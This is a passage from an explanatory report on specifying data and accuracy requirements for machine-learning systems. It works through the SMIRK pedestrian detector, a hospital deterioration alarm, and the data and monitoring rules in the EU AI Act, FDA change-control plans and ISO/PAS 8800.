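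| Accurate | The box around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger than necessary | They relied on the simulator, which knows the exact position |

Another table links 19 data requirements to the 12 requirements on the model, so a reviewer can see which data support which claim.

The requirement on pace is precise enough for an outsider to find a gap in the data. The developers list the speeds of the pedestrians in their images as 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second. The fastest speed, 14.4 km/h, is close to the required 15, but no pedestrian stands still. A plot of box shapes could hardly have revealed this. Three of the later simulated drives did include a standing pedestrian, and the car braked each time. A reviewer cannot check the fairness requirement in the same way, because it contains no number. Women make up 37.5% of the pedestrians in the images and 31% of people killed in such accidents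 in Sweden, but whether 37.5% is enough is a matter of opinion.

### What the SMIRK tests found

The numerical limits did find a fault. On the verification images, the model alone produced too many false detections, and it met the limit only with the safety cage:

| | Limit | Model alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
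| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The cage also raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Someone Heyn and colleagues interviewed had described the same effect, saying that a system loses some true detections when a second check has to confirm each one.

The overall miss rate is 3.2%, but the rate differs between pedestrians. The verification images show a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. By these counts, the system missed him in about 9% of the images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. This is probably because nobody in the training images wore work clothes, so he looked unlike the people in them.

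The system still meets its requirement because the limit applies to all pedestrians together. SMIRK must also identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, but the developers set no numerical limit for this. If they had applied the 7% limit to each kind of pedestrian separately, the system would have failed. The car braked in every simulated drive with the construction worker, so the misses in single images did not cause a failure there.

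To choose those drives, the developers listed six factors, such as the pedestrian's appearance, speed and direction, whose values make 2,430 combinations. They picked 25 combinations by a method intended to cover every pair of values at least once, and report that it did. This can't be right, because six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each drive covers only one of those pairs. For example, no drive has a child walking straight towards the car.

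SMIRK braked in all 25 drives but hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead was running towards the car, which hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both drives counted as passes because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent. Jackson and Zave would call this requirement a specification of the machine. People want the car not to hit anyone, which is a condition on the environment, and a team that writes only the specification may never measure whether that condition is met.

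### Scoring a data set against its goals

AMLAS requires a lot of expertise. In *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems*, Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler method for people who are not experts in machine learning. Their method uses a goal model, a diagram that breaks a general goal into smaller ones until each leads to a task or a measurement. The general goal is suitable data, and its four branches are quantity, quality, management and ethics.

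The user answers questions about the project, such as whether the data are about people and how often the developers will update the model, and the answers set the importance of each goal. For example, fresh data matter little if the model will never change. Each measured goal gets a worst value, a threshold and a target. The method then combines all of this into a score from 0 to 100. Yamani and colleagues suggest rejecting data sets that score below 70 and choosing the highest-scoring one that remains.

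They tried the method on two earlier projects. One aimed to detect anaemia from videos of fingertips. The original plan, with 100 participants, scored well. The project actually collected data from 80 people, with too few men, too few people with fair skin and too few with moderate or severe anaemia. These data scored badly, and the project had stopped after low sensitivity and poor accuracy for people with fair skin. The other project forecast sunlight for solar panels. Two years of records were enough in one city but not in Najran, where months were missing and the rainfall had been unusual.

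The scores matched what had happened, but the researchers already knew the outcomes when they assigned the scores. A stronger test would score data sets before anyone has trained a model on them. Yamani and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their thresholds come from practitioners' rules of thumb. For data in tables, the threshold is ten records per input or per class, whichever gives more. If the hospital alarm has 30 inputs, 300 patients would meet this threshold. About 30 would deteriorate, probably including at most one dialysis patient. A single score may also let strengths elsewhere make up for a missing group, as average accuracy does.

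### A specification for the hospital alarm

For the hospital alarm, a short specification could look like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population and use | The alarm scores every adult on the general wards once, on admission, all year. A nurse examines each flagged patient. Nobody uses the score to decide whom to send home. |
| Label | A case is a patient who dies, moves to intensive care or needs emergency treatment within seven days. A doctor who does not see the score decides doubtful cases. |
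| Minimum cases | 260 cases among randomly chosen test patients and, counted separately, 40 cases among dialysis patients |
| Splitting rule | Developers train on patients admitted before 2025 and test on patients first admitted in 2025. The inputs contain only what staff had recorded when the alarm would have given its score. |
| Measures | The lower end of the 95% interval is at least 80% for sensitivity, 30% for precision and 70% for sensitivity among dialysis patients. |
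| Labels in use | Each day, a nurse establishes the outcomes of 50 patients, chosen at random from those whom the alarm scored a week earlier, flagged or not. |
| Alert threshold | An input is missing twice as often as in the test, or the lower bound on the share of missed cases exceeds 20%. |
| Action after a missing input | The engineer on duty repairs the data supply the same day. |
| Action after too many missed cases | The head nurse adds regular manual checks on every ward. The medical director decides whether to repair or replace the alarm, and any new version has to pass the full test. |

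To show a sensitivity of 80% for dialysis patients as firmly as for everyone else, the hospital would need the records of about 130,000 patients. It therefore accepts a lower limit for this group, which 34 detected cases out of 40 would just satisfy. To find 40 cases, it needs the records of about 400 dialysis patients, which it can gather over several years if the oldest records are still representative. Doctors can read in the specification that the evidence for these patients is weaker and watch them more closely.

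The label includes emergency treatment because otherwise every deterioration that an alert prevents would look like a false alarm. But this makes the label depend partly on doctors' judgement, which caused problems for Epic's sepsis model. Hiding the score from the doctor who decides doubtful cases reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The hospital can also work out in advance how long its monitor will take to raise an alert. If 10% of patients are cases, fifty reviews a day find about five cases. If the alarm starts to miss 35% of cases, the betting game needs about 60 cases to detect the change, so the monitor's alert comes after roughly three weeks, including the week of waiting for outcomes. If the alarm misses 25%, the alert takes about four months. If that is too long, the hospital has to pay for more reviews.

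Alenezi gives such specifications a mathematical form. A specification S consists of evaluation data D, measures m₁, m₂ and so on, and a limit τ for each measure. The systems it accepts are

A(S) = {c : m_j(B(c), D) meets τ_j for every j}.

Here c is a complete configuration, meaning the exact code, data, model, instructions and software environment, and B(c) is its behaviour. If a supplier changes any part of c, the hospital has to test the new configuration. Because a test uses a limited sample, Alenezi also wants a limit δ on the chance of accepting a system that should fail. With 95% intervals, δ is 2.5% for each of the hospital's measures.

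The formula doesn't cover how well D represents the patients, so someone could satisfy it with test data from the wrong hospital. The rows on population, label and splitting rule are meant to prevent this, and checking them takes knowledge of the hospital as well as arithmetic.

### Conditions that nobody lists

A serious objection to listing conditions is that no list is complete. SMIRK's six factors make 2,430 combinations, and adding ten factors with only two values each would raise that to almost 2.5 million. A longer list also doesn't solve the deeper problem that the dangerous condition may be one nobody has thought of. The hospital could hardly have listed a blood thinner that did not exist when it wrote the specification. A long list may also do harm if people take it as proof that the system is safe.

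The usual argument for stating an assumption is that a team can then at least monitor it. *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a camera system that needs a minimum brightness to identify objects. The developers write this minimum down as a data requirement, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the average brightness of the live images falls below it. Without the written limit, the system would keep running at dusk and nobody would know that its test results no longer applied.

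This reply works for brightness but not for the blood thinner. To catch conditions that nobody listed, developers can try to detect any unfamiliar input, as SMIRK's safety cage does. When SMIRK's developers gave the cage the whole image, it detected large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog but not a cone or a sphere in the road. When they gave it only the area around the detected object, it rejected these shapes but also many images of the construction worker. Within ten metres, the cage was so unreliable that they switched it off.

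Checking the outcomes of randomly chosen patients is a better answer because it doesn't depend on a list of conditions. If the alarm misses more cases, the reviews will eventually show it, whether the cause is a new drug, a new ward or something staff never identify. The list is still useful because a check on a listed condition can raise an alert on the first day, while outcome reviews might take months. Outcome reviews also come too late where a single failure can kill someone, as with a car's brakes, so developers of such systems depend much more on having listed the right conditions.

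### Do these methods reduce failures?

The evidence for these methods mostly concerns whether people can use them and find them sensible. SMIRK shows that a team can carry out all six stages of AMLAS and produce the 34 documents it requires, although even a very simple system leads to a large safety case. But Borg and colleagues did not compare their team with one that worked without AMLAS, so they can't say how many faults the method prevented. They also worked in a simulator, where nothing appears on the road unless a programmer puts it there, whereas a real road has animals, shadows and litter that could cause false detections.

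Some studies instead ask practitioners whether they support the proposals. Heyn and colleagues asked six people with experience in requirements engineering whether they agreed with the group's recommendations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) reports 143 responses from practitioners to a survey on 43 proposed requirements. Larger surveys can show more reliably which requirements practitioners support, but they cannot show whether systems that meet those requirements fail less often.

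Individual cases provide better evidence and make it plausible that the methods help. The limit on false detections exposed a fault in SMIRK's model, which the safety cage then corrected. A written requirement on sycophancy, with a test attached, might well have stopped OpenAI's faulty update of GPT-4o. These cases don't show how much the methods help, and Alenezi likewise concludes that the benefit of combining data and software engineering is "insufficiently quantified". To measure it, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without a written specification and count the failures after release.

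## What do laws and standards demand?

The hospital chose the 80% sensitivity that its alarm's specification requires. Laws and standards rarely set such figures. They mostly require the maker to choose its own, justify them and keep records, and they differ in who checks the result.

### Data under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products that an outside body must assess before sale, or because they protect the safety of such products. The hospital alarm would normally be a medical device and so belong to this group. Other systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which includes remote biometric identification. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

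The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current wording of the rules on data. Training, validation and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible", and take into account the setting where people will use the system. The Commission's summary on the same page leaves out the qualifiers and says that the data must be representative and free of errors. The summary has no legal force, and hospitals could not meet its unqualified requirement because their records always contain some errors.

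Article 10 doesn't say how many dialysis patients are enough. The provider decides, and it also writes the intended purpose against which an inspector will judge that decision. If its data includes no dialysis patients, the provider can collect more records or exclude these patients from the intended purpose. Excluding them is cheaper, and it is honest if the instructions state the exclusion clearly, but the hospital then has to keep the alarm from scoring dialysis patients, who are on the same wards as everyone else.

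Providers may also meet the criteria by combining data sets, for example by adding records from a dialysis clinic, though the model may then learn a shortcut from differences between the sources.

The article is more specific about procedure. Providers must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could cause harm or discrimination. They must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under this rule, the developers of the algorithm that predicted medical spending would have had to write down that they were using spending as a measure of the need for care. A reviewer can question such an assumption more easily once it is written down, though the rule doesn't forbid it.

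Checking whether a system treats ethnic groups differently requires data on patients' ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, allows deployers as well as providers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and, among other conditions, where no other data would work. A hospital could therefore check its own alarm for bias, but the Act doesn't require it to.

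### Accuracy, feedback and monitoring

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. *Recital 74* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The provider must declare in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics it used to measure accuracy.

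The provider chooses those measures. If the alarm's instructions declare a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, both figures still hold in a hospital where only 5% of patients are cases, but precision there is 23%. A buyer should therefore ask for the precision at its own case rate, or calculate it.

Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, but only for systems that keep learning after release. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback more broadly, as one cause of distribution shift. The hospital alarm doesn't learn on the ward, so this part of Article 15 doesn't apply to it, even though the treatment it prompts removes cases from the records. Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring a provider that retrains the alarm on those records to examine them for bias, especially where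 outputs influence future inputs.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" after the sale, for as long as the system is in use. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also write a monitoring plan. The article does not specify a sample size, how often to check, or what threshold should trigger an alert.

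A strict reading of Article 72 still rules out a plan that only compares inputs and scores, which would have missed the effect of the new blood thinner. To evaluate accuracy, the provider needs outcomes, which the hospital holds. Article 72 states only that deployers "may" supply data. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, but a provider that wants 50 random reviews a day should require them in the contract.

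If a provider has reason to think its system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. The declared accuracy could matter here, because an alarm sold with a sensitivity of 85% that now catches 75% of cases is hardly performing consistently. But the Act doesn't specify how large a fall counts as a breach.

### The duties start later than planned

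The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. It cited late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, but that article is about whether high-risk systems meet the postponed requirements, so it can have little effect until those requirements apply.

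The amendment also dropped the planned binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so providers have more freedom to fit their plans to their organisation. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where medical device law and similar laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that providers can skip duplicate requirements.

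Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If the alarm first goes on sale in July 2028, a private hospital could still buy it in 2032 without the Act's data rules applying. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

An old alarm can become less accurate for years as its patients change and still remain exempt, because its design has not changed. If regulators treat retraining as a significant change, the exemption also gives the provider a reason not to retrain a model whose performance is declining. Medical device law applies to the alarm throughout, which limits the damage.

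### Standards for "sufficiently representative"

European standards could make the vague terms easier to check. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a system is presumed to comply with the law if it meets a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the system breaks the law. At the Commission's request, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards in ten areas, including data sets, accuracy, robustness and quality management.

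CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards, on quality management, in July. The standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Quality management concerns a company's procedures and responsibilities. A provider can have a sound procedure for checking data and still accept data with too few dialysis patients.

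The standards on data sets, bias and risk management were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The draft on data sets defines metrics and methods for assessing qualities such as representativeness and completeness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a description of the draft by DIN, the German standards institute. The standard might not set limits, however, so the alarm's provider could have a way to measure how much its data differ from a hospital's patients but still have to decide for itself how much difference is acceptable.

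Davenport (2025), the head of the group that writes the drafts, described them in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The June 2025 version had a section on the independence of test data, which could help prevent leakage. Davenport asked for help with measures of bias. The group had not tried to standardise the permission to use sensitive data, partly because nobody knew how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

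To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft can skip the final vote if its public enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When a draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry go into the next version. If this happens to the draft on data sets, providers may have to work for some time with a definition of representativeness that has known weaknesses.

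### Approving a change in advance

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which makes it impractical to keep a model up to date by retraining it often. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This section allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

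The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts. The maker of the hospital alarm might fill them in like this:

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Hospital alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the maker intends to make | Retrain once a year on recent records and choose a new threshold. The inputs and the intended patients stay the same. |
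| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release | Test on at least 260 new cases. Release the new version only if the lower ends of the 95% intervals are at least 80% for sensitivity and 30% for precision. |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker controls the risks | Retraining may harm dialysis patients, so test the new version on them separately. |

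The retrained alarm that caught only 76% of cases would fail this protocol, and the maker could not release it. Adding a new blood test as an input would require an ordinary review, because the plan doesn't mention that change.

A plan permits updates but doesn't by itself require any. A maker with approval to retrain a model every year could still leave it unchanged and in use as its performance declines. However, Section 515C lets the FDA require that a plan include performance requirements for the changes and a duty to notify if the device doesn't function as intended under the plan.

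The FDA sets no general numerical threshold for how representative data must be. In 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles of good machine-learning practice, under which data sets should represent the intended patient population. The manufacturer proposes what that means for its device, and FDA staff judge the proposal before the device is sold.

In September 2025, the FDA was still gathering ideas on how to measure performance in use. It asked the public about suitable measures, sources of data and what should trigger a closer evaluation. The request imposed no new duties on makers.

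### Why reports of harm rarely reveal drift

Medical device makers must already report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the reporting system is not enough to assess whether such devices are safe and effective, partly because it was designed for devices that break and is poorly suited to problems like distribution shift.

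The hospital alarm shows why. If it scores 900 patients a day and 5% are cases, it misses about seven cases a day at 85% sensitivity and about 11 at 75%. A nurse who finds a missed patient has seen many before and can't tell from this patient's record that the alarm has become worse. To detect the decline, someone has to compare the missed cases with all cases. A database of incidents isn't enough for that, because it omits the cases the alarm caught.

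Recalls have the same limitation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices and found 182 recalls, which affected 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests faults that were present at release rather than slow decline. The recalls don't show that drift is rare, because a recall begins when somebody notices a problem, and a gradual fall in accuracy is easy to overlook. The most common reason for a recall was a diagnostic or measurement error, which could include errors caused by drift.

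### Learned software in cars

Little of the AI Act applies directly to cars and aircraft. Their own laws are to adopt corresponding requirements later, and in July 2026 the European Union moved machinery into the same group. For aviation, the amendment requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. Aircraft makers are therefore likely to face rules on data, but the amendment doesn't set them out.

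The main ISO standard that car makers work with, ISO 26262, deals with hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the situation and how well they could control it. They use the rating to derive requirements for the hardware and software. For a program that calculates brake pressure, they can trace each requirement to particular lines of code and check that their tests have run every branch.

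Checking that tests run all the code gives little help with a model that recognises pedestrians, because its behaviour depends mainly on data rather than instructions, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues note in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). In a typical neural network, every image passes through the same calculations. A single photo of an empty road can therefore run all the code without showing whether the model recognises a child.

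The term "malfunction" doesn't fit well either. If the model misses a child who looks unlike anyone in its training data, no part of the car has broken. Uber's test car likewise discarded the woman's earlier positions because engineers had designed the software to do so. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, but it is not specifically about machine learning.

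ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI to both. It treats a data set much like a safety-related part of the car. Engineers derive requirements for the data from an analysis of what could go wrong, then design, collect and check the data against those requirements, and maintain the data set as conditions change. They also write an argument that the system is safe enough, as AMLAS requires. After release, they monitor the system in the field and reassess the argument if the evidence no longer supports it. If cars begin to meet a new kind of electric scooter, for example, the engineers would have to check whether the data set still covers the traffic. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard. It sets no general accuracy limit.

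The three regimes compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act | US device law | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines representative data? | The provider, for the purpose it has stated. A standard is in draft. | The maker proposes a definition and the FDA reviews it. | The car maker, from its own safety analysis |
| Is there a numerical threshold? | No general one. The provider declares its own accuracy. | No general one. The FDA can agree limits for a single device. | No general one. The car maker sets its own. |
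| What must happen when performance falls? | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that no longer complies. | The maker must report serious harm and certain malfunctions. It may update the model within an approved plan. | The car maker reassesses its safety argument and acts on the result. |

### Should the law fix a number?

A single legal minimum could make the hospital alarm worse. If the law required every medical alarm to catch 95% of cases, the hospital could comply by lowering its alarm's threshold. Assuming the scores of cases and non-cases follow normal curves of equal width, the alarm would then flag 40% of patients instead of 22%, and its precision would fall from 39% to 24%. With so many false alarms, nurses might stop responding. For a disease that kills within hours and is easy to treat, catching more cases could justify the extra false alarms.

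Whether a model meets a fixed minimum score also depends on how the outcome is defined. Epic's second sepsis model could pass or fail a minimum AUC depending on the definition of sepsis, so a law that set the minimum would have to set the definition too. A minimum that is demanding now can also become too lenient within a few years as models improve.

However, a provider that sets its own limit can choose it after seeing the test results. An inspector can't measure whether accuracy is "appropriate", and hospitals can't compare alarms whose makers declare different metrics. Writing thresholds into standards is also difficult. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) lists threshold-based standards among the challenges of standardisation under the AI Act.

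Regulators can avoid some of these problems by setting numerical thresholds for one narrow use. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation, against preset thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. It reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and the FDA authorised it. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so its lower end was below the threshold. Someone therefore still has to decide whether the measured value or the lower end of its interval must meet the threshold.

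Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice. A standard could do this by specifying the method and letting each provider choose the limit. It could require every provider to declare the lower end of the 95% interval for each important group of patients, and to state in advance the value at which it will act. A provider whose alarm caught 34 of 40 dialysis patients would then declare a sensitivity of 70% for them, not 85%. Small companies would find the extra testing expensive, and a provider could still choose a low limit, but the hospital would see that limit before buying the alarm.
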